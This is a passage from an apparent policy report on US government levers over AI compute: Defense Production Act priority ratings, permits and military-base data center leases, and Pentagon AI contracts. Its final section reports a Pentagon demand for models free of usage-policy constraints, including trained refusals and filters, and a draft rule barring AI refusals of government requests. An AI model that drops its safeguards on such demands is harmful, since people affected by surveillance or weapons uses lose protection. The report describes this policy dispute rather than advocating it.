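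Section 707 of the act protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they displace. It bars damages and penalties for any act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with a rule or order under the act, even if a court later finds that rule or order invalid.

In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the act's protection also covered priority that officials had requested informally. Eastern had sued over jets that arrived late while the manufacturer and its suppliers gave priority to military needs during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but the appeals court overturned the award. A cloud company could cite this decision if it reassigned a lab's chips to the Pentagon in response to a phone call, though a court might decide differently today.

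The protection stops a lab from collecting damages, but it doesn't clearly require the lab to pay for computing it never received or cancel a right to end the contract, such as the one in Google's deal with SpaceX. The act gives a displaced customer no compensation from the government. The notice rules are written for the buyer with the rated order, so a lab would have to rely on its contract for advance warning.

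### Whether rented compute counts

Rented compute probably falls within Title I. Commerce controls industrial resources, which the Energy Department's order defines as "all materials, services, and facilities" that the president has not assigned to other departments. The resources assigned to other departments, such as food, energy and water, do not include computing. Chips and servers are materials. A cloud contract is most naturally a service, and the regulation's definition of services includes work needed for the use of an industrial resource or for other national defense programs.

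The most detailed published argument concerns buying chips. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, proposed that the president use the act to acquire AI chips for a government-run cloud. Under the proposal, Title III would let the government buy the chips, and Title I would move its orders ahead of other buyers'.

Dodge's case that the act covers chips depends on how Congress has defined national defense. In 2003, Congress added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure to the definition and included "cyber-based" systems. A Senate committee said at the time that it had relied partly on the findings of a presidential commission, which had counted computing equipment and software as critical infrastructure. Dodge also cites two precedents in which the Reagan administration used the act to support research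 on machine intelligence and microelectronics, and the Biden administration used Title I in 2022 to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

The argument for military chips is strong, since the Pentagon already uses AI in its operations. It is weaker for a general public cloud, because a rated order would still need a program determination, and that would be harder to justify for a cloud meant largely for academic research and competition than for one built for an armed service. Dodge acknowledges that government purchases could displace important private uses in the near term.

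Money is a further limit, because the government must still pay for the orders it rates. Dodge suggested using the Defense Production Act Fund, whose balance the law caps at $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. Dodge estimated that the several hundred million dollars then available would buy thousands of Nvidia H100s. That is a small fraction of what Anthropic alone uses. The Pentagon could also put a rating on purchases from its regular budget, so the main constraint is how much Congress gives it for computing.

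### A queue of 100,000 chips

Suppose a compute provider has 100,000 chips. Three labs with unrated contracts rent 90,000 of them, and the other 10,000 are free. The Pentagon sends a DO-rated order for 30,000 chips for six months, and the provider can't install more before the start date. It supplies its 10,000 free chips and must take the remaining 20,000 from the labs.

The rules don't rank unrated customers against each other, so the provider has some choice over who waits. It could cut each lab by 22% or take all 20,000 from the largest one.

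| Lab | Chips before the order | After equal cuts | If the provider cuts only Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 45,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Lab B | 27,000 | 21,000 | 27,000 |
| Lab C | 18,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |

If Lab A were using all its chips for one training run that would have taken 90 days, equal cuts would stretch it to about 116 days, and losing all 20,000 chips would stretch it to 162. These figures assume that training speed falls in proportion to the number of chips. A run designed for a particular cluster could take even longer, because the lab would have to reorganize it.

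At the roughly $3,850 a month per chip that Anthropic pays SpaceX, the Pentagon would pay about $693 million for the six months. The labs would lose access to about $462 million worth of computing but would presumably stop paying for it, so their main losses would be the delay and any higher price for replacements. The provider would lose little, because the Pentagon would pay the ordinary price, including for 10,000 chips the provider had not rented out. The provider would therefore have less reason than the labs to challenge the order.

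A provider with a choice would probably protect the customers it valued most. It might spare a lab it had invested in, or cut off one whose contract allowed it to do so at short notice. If the provider ran its own lab, it could try to keep chips for that lab under the exception for internal use. A rated order to a cloud company could therefore give one lab an advantage over another, even if the order named neither.

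Suppose a DX order arrives in the third month. The table shows how the provider would then divide its chips for two possible order sizes.

| Situation | DX order | DO order | Unrated customers | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rated order | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| After the DO order for 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 | 0 |
| After a later DX order for 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
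| If the DX order is for 80,000 instead | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The provider could fill a DX order for 40,000 chips without cutting the first military order, which is rated DO, by taking another 40,000 from the labs. A DX order would cut into the DO order only if it were for more than 70,000 chips, after the labs had lost all of theirs. The higher rating therefore matters most when military buyers compete with each other, since the labs lose chips to orders with either rating. If the second order were for 80,000 chips and carried only a DO rating, the provider would have to reject the requested date and offer to start when the first order ended.

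### How an allocation order differs

A rated order is a purchase that moves ahead of other purchases. An allocation order is a government instruction about how companies must divide a scarce good or service, whether or not the government has placed an order. Only Commerce can issue an allocation order for industrial resources, but a Pentagon contracting officer can place an ordinary rated order.

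The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* lists three types of allocation action. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity before rated orders arrive. A directive requires a company to take or stop certain actions, and can make it move facilities from one use to another. An allotment sets the maximum quantity that may go to a specific use. For AI compute, a set-aside could keep 5% of a provider's chips free for the military, and a directive could move chips from training to inference.

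Commerce may use allocation only if rated orders can't provide enough, or if relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It must first prepare a plan that names the sources, quantities and dates and evaluates the effect on the civilian market. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and can't make any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. Companies must comply and may not raise their prices or change their terms in response.

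Commerce must meet a stricter test to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The commerce secretary must find in writing that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The secretary must also find that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship." The president must then approve the findings.

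Dodge and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) both describe this test as a condition for any use of Title I. The regulation applies it only to allocation that controls general civilian distribution. This narrower reading fits the government's practice better, because the Pentagon routinely rates contracts without a presidential finding for each material. The test also refers to a "material," a term that clearly covers chips but may not cover rented computing.

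Allocation gives the government more control but could do less harm to any one lab. Suppose the military needs the same 30,000 chips, and Commerce spreads the demand over providers with a total of 1.5 million, so that each sets aside 2% of its chips. The provider in the example would reserve 2,000 of its 10,000 free chips, and its three labs would lose nothing. Allocation would take the government much more work, however. The Energy Department's order treats any request for it as "extraordinary" and requires the department's senior leaders to take part.

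### Who controls the ratings now

President Trump changed the delegations twice in 2026. Before March, Commerce held some of the powers that the government uses to increase domestic energy supplies. An executive order on March 13 let the energy secretary use them directly as well. The order also clarified that department heads don't need the president's approval to use powers they already hold. Covington expects that, over time, these changes could move decisions about grid equipment and power for data centers from Commerce to Energy. In September, a second order let the Interior Department use certain energy powers independently of the Energy Department, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

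The two orders let more officials give some energy projects priority, but neither gave the Energy Department general control over cloud computing. A lab's provider could have all its chips on site and still have to wait for electrical equipment because a rated energy project got it first.

The Energy Department reorganized its procedures for priority ratings on August 5, replacing an order from January 2024. Most of its offices must now send rating requests to its cybersecurity and emergency response office, which also checks for conflicts with other federal programs where feasible. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, approves ratings for its own programs. It must report the total number and dollar value of its DO and DX orders each year.

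When several nuclear security programs pay for a single item that the supplier can't divide, the item gets the highest rating that any of them qualifies for. So if one program with a DX rating helped pay for a shared supercomputer, the order for the whole machine might move ahead of DO and commercial orders for the same parts.

### Letting competitors coordinate

The act also allows voluntary agreements, which protect competing companies from antitrust law when they work together on a defense problem. On June 11, 2026, Trump authorized these agreements for munitions makers. In his memorandum, he found conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

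Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, said the agreements would let companies discuss supply problems and "essentially collude." He had pushed for the idea for nine months, according to Roque (2026) in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. The talks are meant to address limited production capacity, parts that take a long time to make, and other bottlenecks.

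The June memorandum covers munitions, not computing. A similar agreement for cloud companies could let Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle decide together which of them would supply the military. They might find spare capacity that no single company could offer, which would reduce the need to displace labs. They would also learn about each other's capacity, and Anthropic's main suppliers might all have agreed on how to share the shortage.

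### Whether the government has used a rating for AI compute

There is no public evidence that a rated order has taken rented AI capacity away from a lab. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 account of recent uses covers the Covid-19 pandemic, munitions, clean energy, minerals and domestic energy production, but includes no order for AI compute. Dodge cited no such order in 2024 either.

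Some AI equipment may still have carried a rating. The Pentagon routinely puts DO ratings on most of its contracts and seldom publishes details of individual orders. Some military purchases of servers have probably been rated. Such a rating may never affect other customers if the supplier can deliver on time without delaying their orders.

The Pentagon's talks with SpaceX show how priority ratings could affect AI labs without a special presidential order. If the Pentagon signs a contract and gives it a routine DO rating, SpaceX would have to put that contract ahead of Anthropic's and Google's whenever it could not serve all three. The two labs might not notice any change until there was a shortage or a power failure.

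A rated order for capacity also raises different legal questions from an attempt to make a lab change its model or usage restrictions.

### Expiry and reform

Most of the act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The original law let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The government can therefore use Title I to buy computing ahead of other customers, but not to seize a data center.

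The powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, then used the annual defense policy law to extend them to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, in a temporary spending law that Trump signed on September 2, runs to December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the provision.

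If Congress misses that date, agencies will lose the power to sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but contracts that already have a rating will keep it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's analysis of the 2025 lapse, adds that agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under framework contracts rated before the lapse. Section 707, which protects suppliers from lawsuits, doesn't expire, and neither do the rules on voluntary agreements. A short lapse would therefore give labs only partial relief, especially if their provider already had a rated framework contract with the Pentagon.

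The main reform bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the temporary powers until September 30, 2031. It would also limit Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, natural disasters declared under federal disaster law, and public health emergencies. At present the president can use Title I whenever it seems "necessary or appropriate" for the national defense.

This limit could greatly affect routine military orders, because the Pentagon now rates them without an emergency. It would constrain the government less in a serious dispute over AI compute. Officials might try to connect data centers to the national energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025, or the president could declare a new emergency about computing. A new declaration would at least make the reason public before the Pentagon displaced civilian customers.

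Critics want a narrower law because presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes far from military supply. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that subsidizes favored industries. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) argues for keeping the act but refocusing it. It finds that the act has filled gaps in particular emergencies but has had mixed results in making lasting improvements to the defense industry.

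Defenders of the act value the same flexibility. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported renewal and described the act as a way to bring supply chains back to the United States and respond to emergencies. Much of this debate concerns subsidies and supply chains, which fall mainly under Title III. The limits on Title I matter more to a lab, because Title I can push its contracts down the queue.

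The House Financial Services Committee approved the reform bill 41–0 in April 2026. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio offered it as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill. The September spending law extended the existing powers without adopting the proposed limits.

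## How permits, public land and power decide who can build

Permits, land and electricity determine which new data centers open and when, whereas priority ratings affect who gets existing compute. The government can favor a project through an infrastructure designation, which is an official finding that a facility or type of facility matters to national security. In the United States, that finding can lead to faster permits, federal finance or a site on a military base. These benefits go mainly to whoever builds the data center, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the data centers they use.

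### What time and cheaper finance are worth

Suppose a developer borrows $2 billion at an assumed interest rate of 8% to build a data center with 30,000 chips. The developer would pay $160 million a year in interest. A federal loan guarantee that lowered the rate to 6% would save $40 million a year.

Opening six months earlier would be worth far more during a shortage. Six months' rent at SpaceX's price would be about $693 million, the same as for the Pentagon's hypothetical order of equal size. Much of that revenue would still come with a later opening, but chips lose value quickly, and a customer who can't wait may sign with someone else.

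A designation can shorten only the delays that government causes, so a developer with every permit may still wait years for a transformer or a gas turbine.

### The July 2025 permitting order

The main federal policy is Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electric load for AI work such as training or inference. The order also covers projects that supply data centers, including power plants, transformers, chips and networking equipment.

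Either kind of project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it. Every data center project meets the 100-megawatt threshold by definition, so it qualifies whether or not it protects national security. The security criterion matters more for supply projects, which have no minimum size. A small transformer factory, for example, could qualify by protecting national security.

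| Benefit | Who decides | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and advance purchase agreements | Commerce Department, in consultation with the White House science office | Cost of finance |
| Exemptions from full environmental study for routine types of work | Individual agencies, with the Council on Environmental Quality | Time before construction |
| A published permit schedule | Head of the federal permitting council | Coordination among agencies |
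| Sites on civilian federal land | Interior and Energy departments, in consultation with Commerce | Access to land |
| Sites on military bases | Secretary of defense | Access to land |

The published schedules come from FAST-41, a 2015 law. A "transparency project", the law's lower level, gets a page on a public dashboard. A "covered project", the higher level, also gets a binding joint timetable for the agencies, and opponents have only two years to sue over its federal permits. The order directs the permitting council to move eligible projects to the higher level quickly.

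Another provision makes federal money less likely to delay a project. Agencies must normally study the environmental effects of major federal actions, which can include financing a private project. Under the order, officials presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to require a study. The $2 billion data center could therefore borrow $900 million from the government without the loan itself triggering a study. A lease of federal land could still trigger one.

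Most of these benefits depend on an official's judgment, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Interior and Energy consult Commerce about which sponsors should get sites, so an administration could favor companies it considers cooperative. The order doesn't make access conditional on an "any lawful use" clause or any other term in a lab's military contracts.

The faster permits may take time to arrive. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that many parts of the order require changes to existing regulations, a long process that is likely to bring lawsuits. Leasing military land needs no new rule, which probably explains why the armed forces moved first.

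In August 2026, data centers came off the critical technologies list. This probably changed little for developers, because none of the order's four tests refers to the list. Proposals to treat data centers as critical infrastructure could have more effect. That status would strengthen the case for giving data centers priority orders or federal money under the Defense Production Act, but it wouldn't provide a site or a permit.

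### Title III money for energy equipment

On April 20, 2026, Trump issued five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the part that finances production. The two that matter most for data centers are the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), on grid equipment, and *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large-scale energy infrastructure. Both rest on the national energy emergency declared in January 2025. The other three cover natural gas, coal and petroleum, according to FAS's *Trump's DPA Play*.

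The determinations let the Energy Department offer grants, loans, purchase commitments and other incentives, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A purchase commitment helps manufacturers that fear demand won't last. If the department promises to buy a transformer factory's output, the manufacturer can borrow against that promise and build the factory sooner.

Title III normally requires the president to find, among other things, that industry can't be expected to provide the needed capacity in time without help. The determinations waive such requirements, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid*. The waiver lets the department act faster but removes a check on whether a subsidy is necessary.

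Spending is much harder to trace. The trade magazine ENR reported in April that the administration had named no projects or funding, and there appears to be no published total for spending since then. The determinations place no direct requirements on companies, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. The department still needs money from Congress, and its Title III powers have the same December 11 deadline as Title I.

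Even a well-funded program would help equipment makers first, then utilities and power developers, then data center owners. A factory that starts construction in 2027 can't relieve a transformer shortage that year.

### The first leases on military bases

Section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code lets the armed forces lease out land that they want to keep but aren't fully using. The military calls a long-term commercial lease of this kind an enhanced use lease. The company leasing the land pays for construction and operates what it builds, while the government still owns the land.

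The Army first offered land for data centers at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) offered 50-year leases for at least fair market rent, in cash or in kind. Its stated aim was "to maximize the financial return" on the land. Projects had to be viable without Army money, and bidders couldn't negotiate the main lease terms. According to the consulting firm Strategic Partnerships, bidders also had to plan for at least 100 megawatts of on-site power, with enough for the full data center within five years of signing.

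In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations over data centers on Army land. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the investment firm Carlyle would get about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would get about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army expected computing to begin at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal 2029.

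| Site | Developer | Tenant | Owed in return for the land | Capacity for the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss | Carlyle | None announced | At least fair market rent, in cash or in kind | A secure portion of undisclosed size |
| Dugway | CyrusOne | None announced | The same | Some computing, amount undisclosed |
| Nine bases offered in November 2026 | Not yet chosen | Not yet chosen | Emergency power for the base | Top-secret campuses preferred |

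Carlyle would use most of the Fort Bliss capacity for its own business, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The Army wants about 100 megawatts of computing there by late 2027 and expects the site to need 3 gigawatts by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. Army officials said in April that gas turbines were the most likely power source, but they hadn't decided who would build them or whether the site would connect to the local grid.

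The expected investment seems too low for a 3-gigawatt site. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports only that each project would cost billions of dollars. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Exchanging land for compute"), which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives about $2 billion for each. Meta's data center in El Paso will cost $10 billion and need 1 gigawatt, so a 3-gigawatt site would cost about $30 billion at the same rate. The $2 billion probably covers only a first phase.

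The same article reports that the developers pay nothing for the land and give the Army computing instead. That can satisfy the Army's demand for market rent if the computing counts as payment in kind, but land rent doesn't buy much computing. If the Fort Bliss site is worth $100,000 an acre and the annual rent is 5% of its value, Carlyle would owe about $6.9 million a year, enough to rent about 150 chips at SpaceX's price. The Army would have to get far more than market rent, or pay for most of its computing separately, to obtain a significant share of the computing at a site this size.

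It is also unclear how far the Fort Bliss deal has advanced. In April, Army officials said they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by In These Times in December, reports that Carlyle has now leased the land.

### Whether the Army could take the rest

Neither the Army's solicitation notice nor its March announcement mentions a right to take over commercial capacity in an emergency. The Army would have other ways to get that capacity. If the provider sells computing, the Pentagon could send it a rated order, as it could to a provider anywhere else in the country.

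The Army also has power as a landlord. Under Section 2667, a lease must let the military revoke it at any time, unless the secretary concerned finds that omitting this clause would promote the national defense or serve the public interest. Lenders would presumably insist on that finding before financing a multibillion-dollar building. Even if the Army could revoke a lease, it would get its land back but not necessarily a contract for the chips.

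Smaller forms of control are more likely to matter day to day. The government may keep inspection rights and impose its own security and environmental rules throughout construction and operation, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). If a lab rented space on a base, those rules could apply to its access to its own servers.

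The Air Force has offered similar leases. Its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* describes an October 2025 offer for unused land on selected bases. Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases* reports that a lease could last 50 years, or longer if that promoted national defense. The bases were in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee, and the Air Force later added three sites in Alaska. Most of these newer proposals have not led to contracts.

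### Why the November offer requires a power plant

The Army's second round, in June 2026, sought only power plants. Companies were invited to build them on Army land and sell the electricity to the commercial grid (U.S. Army, *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*). The third round, opened on November 19, combines the purposes of the first two.

J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reports that the Army prefers a power plant and a data center on one campus, and will consider a power plant alone but not a data center alone. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, quotes the solicitation on both points. J News Network also reports that each power project must be able to restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and supply it for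 at least 14 days.

That requirement raises the cost of using the land above the rent. A base that uses an average of 50 megawatts needs 16,800 megawatt-hours over 14 days. Storing that much in batteries alone would be extremely expensive, so most bidders will probably propose gas turbines or another source that can run continuously. The developer also has to keep enough generating capacity available for the base even when its own customers want the same electricity. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) also presents the 14-day rule as a central condition of the offer.

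The nine bases are Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Tooele Army Depot in Utah and Sierra Army Depot in California. The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due on January 18, 2027, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The first leases were twice as long. Owners replace chips well within 25 years, but a shorter lease gives them less time to recover the cost of a power plant.

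Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026) reports that the Army wants energy resilience for its bases in return for the land. Its first choice for the data centers is hardened, isolated campuses for top-secret work, and its second is large commercial facilities for AI. A civilian lab could rent space only in the commercial facilities.

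### Objections in Congress

Local opposition has made federal sites more valuable to developers. In the November 2026 elections, voters approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to In These Times. Residents have fewer ways to block construction on a military base, although the Army's first solicitation required developers to follow applicable state and local laws.

Representative Veronica Escobar, a Democrat whose district includes El Paso, has made the most specific objections. In a letter to the Army secretary in May, Escobar (2026) asked the Army to slow the Fort Bliss project and consider moving it farther from homes. The Army planned to start its environmental review soon after signing a preliminary agreement and to finish it by the end of the year. Escobar argued that officials couldn't properly study the effects while the power source, water supply and other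 basic details were undecided. She also pointed out that the Army hadn't completed its assessment of terrorist threats to the site, which is beside the base's outer fence.

Army officials replied to such concerns by calling the data centers a strategic priority. They promised the Fort Bliss project would be "water neutral" and wouldn't affect residents' water or electricity bills, but they had not explained how it would replace the water it used.

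In June, Escobar proposed an amendment in the House Appropriations Committee to deny federal funds for a policy of building data centers without local input, but Republicans rejected it (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Escobar's proposed amendment to block data center policy rejected*). Later that month, the House defense spending bill gained milder language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Objections continued in July, when *'It's just not right'* (Raw Story, 2026) relayed a Politico report that lawmakers were questioning the leases.

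Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed adding a stronger check to the annual defense policy bill. His text, published by the House Armed Services Committee as *Certification Required for Department of Defense Agreements Authorizing the Construction or Operation*, would bar the Pentagon from signing a data center lease until 90 days after it sends Congress a written certification. The secretary of defense would have to describe the data center's operational military use and determine that it poses no risk to national defense. This would make it hard to justify a mainly commercial data center by pointing to a small secure section. The committee rejected at least one data center amendment in early June, possibly this one (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*).

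A provision from Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, would go further by barring companies on leased military land from using data center equipment with certain foreign-made circuit boards, advanced semiconductors and other parts the Pentagon considers security risks. The House passed the fiscal 2027 policy bill with this provision in July, according to *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (BenLurkin, 2026), a repost of a Newsmax story.

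The Army opposes such limits because US factories don't yet make some of the necessary parts. A senior Army official told reporters that two proposals aimed at Chinese equipment would discourage private investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). In July the Army estimated that more than $1.3 billion in planned investment was at risk. That is less than the $2 billion reported for Fort Bliss alone, so the estimate seems to leave out some of the investment. The Army's supply argument is plausible, but it also confirms the lawmakers' point that these data centers would depend on foreign parts.

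The provision isn't yet law. The American Subcontractors Association's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* reported in the summer that the Senate would write its own version and that the two chambers probably wouldn't vote on a compromise until after the midterm elections. If the ban becomes law, base sites would be less attractive to cloud companies that use the same equipment everywhere, because they would need a separate supply chain for each site.

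### Who gets the benefit

The permitting order names the "project sponsor," the company that leads in financing and supporting a project, as the government's main partner. Google, Meta and SpaceX can be sponsors of data centers their own labs will use. Meta's 1-gigawatt El Paso site, for example, is ten times the minimum size the order requires. Anthropic usually can't be a sponsor, because it leases its computing even under Anthropic Direct. OpenAI is sometimes more directly involved in construction, as with the New Mexico campus it is building with Oracle.

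Cheaper finance makes little difference to labs that rent. The $40 million annual saving from the loan guarantee comes to about $111 a month for each of the 30,000 chips, or 3% of the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX. Developers have no reason to pass on even that much while several labs are competing for the same chips. Labs gain more from getting extra capacity sooner.

A lab that rents on an Army base also takes on a risk it wouldn't face on private land. The developer it rents from would have its own agreement with the Army and would need to keep the Army satisfied for 25 or 50 years. If the Pentagon fell out with the lab, the developer might decide not to renew the lab's contract, even if nobody in the government asked it to.

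## Which labs win military contracts and on what terms

Four of the five largest US labs have sold their models to the Pentagon. The contracts bring in little money by the labs' standards, and the published terms don't include chips, secure buildings or loans for the labs. They mainly affect how much a lab can limit what customers do. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has demanded an "any lawful use" clause, and the labs that accepted one kept different amounts of control over their models.

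### How the Pentagon buys access to models

The Pentagon can sign an agreement directly with an AI lab, which lets the lab negotiate its own usage restrictions. It can also get access to a model through a compute provider that resells it, in which case the provider may be the only company with a government contract.

Labs can also reach the military through defense software firms. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but its Claude models also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that a private agreement between the software firm and the lab may then set the terms of the military's use of the model. The lab's own contract with the government may not cover that use. Maven can also bring a lab new military users quickly. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told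 reporters in September 2026 that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster.

The legal form of a deal affects what a lab can do in a dispute. Federal agencies most often buy AI as commercial software, on commercial terms, under Part 12 of the government's main purchasing rules, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs were other transaction agreements, a looser form that falls outside those rules.

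Under an ordinary contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. Other transaction agreements have no standard dispute procedure. A lab working under one has only the termination rights and remedies it negotiated, so two labs with the same usage restrictions could have very different power to enforce them.

### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award had already become public in June, and some reports counted it twice. *Pentagon Awards AI Contracts to OpenAI, xAI, Google, and Anthropic* explains that it was one of these four agreements.

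A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under an agreement. The Pentagon commits money in smaller amounts as it orders work, and pays it out later. According to its contract notice, it committed just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, or about 1% of the $200 million ceiling. There appears to be no published total of its spending under the four agreements since then. Even the full $200 million would equal less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

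The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting." All four agreements provide for the labs and the Pentagon to share information with each other. According to the AI Now Institute, the labs also had to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks their future models might pose. The institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, doubted the Pentagon's premise that the labs were especially good at such forecasts.

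The 2025 agreements gave the labs a role in shaping military AI, which may have been worth more to them than the payments. The agreements also allowed usage restrictions. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as permitted uses.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the Pentagon's position on AI contracts in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He told the department's acquisition chief to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

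Tillipman reads that second phrase as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Besides writing restrictions into the contract, a lab can train the model to refuse certain requests or add filters that block them. If Tillipman is right, a lab that accepted the clause but kept its filters would have met only part of the demand.

The same memorandum calls for new models to be on Pentagon systems within 30 days of their public release and makes this a "primary procurement criterion." Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend.

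The clause may spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar rule. It would stop AI systems from refusing government requests based on a company's discretionary policies. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules for the industry, because no other part of the federal government buys as much technology.

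### The classified deals of 2026

The Pentagon then negotiated with the labs over using their models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on surveillance and weapons, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it. By then xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems. OpenAI reached a deal on February 27, the day the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Google followed in late April.

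On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's categories for classified computing.

The announcement made the deals sound more uniform and more final than they probably were. DefenseScoop (2026) described all eight agreements as signed, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still settling details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The companies also sell different things. Some mainly supply chips or computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon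 had chosen Reflection and whether all eight companies had accepted the same language.

Of the five labs that use the most compute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's lab had been approved for classified work, either directly or through their parent companies. Anthropic was excluded, and Meta was not on the list of approved companies.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has published more of its contract than any other lab has. The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes." Most of the limits that follow refer to existing law and Pentagon policy.

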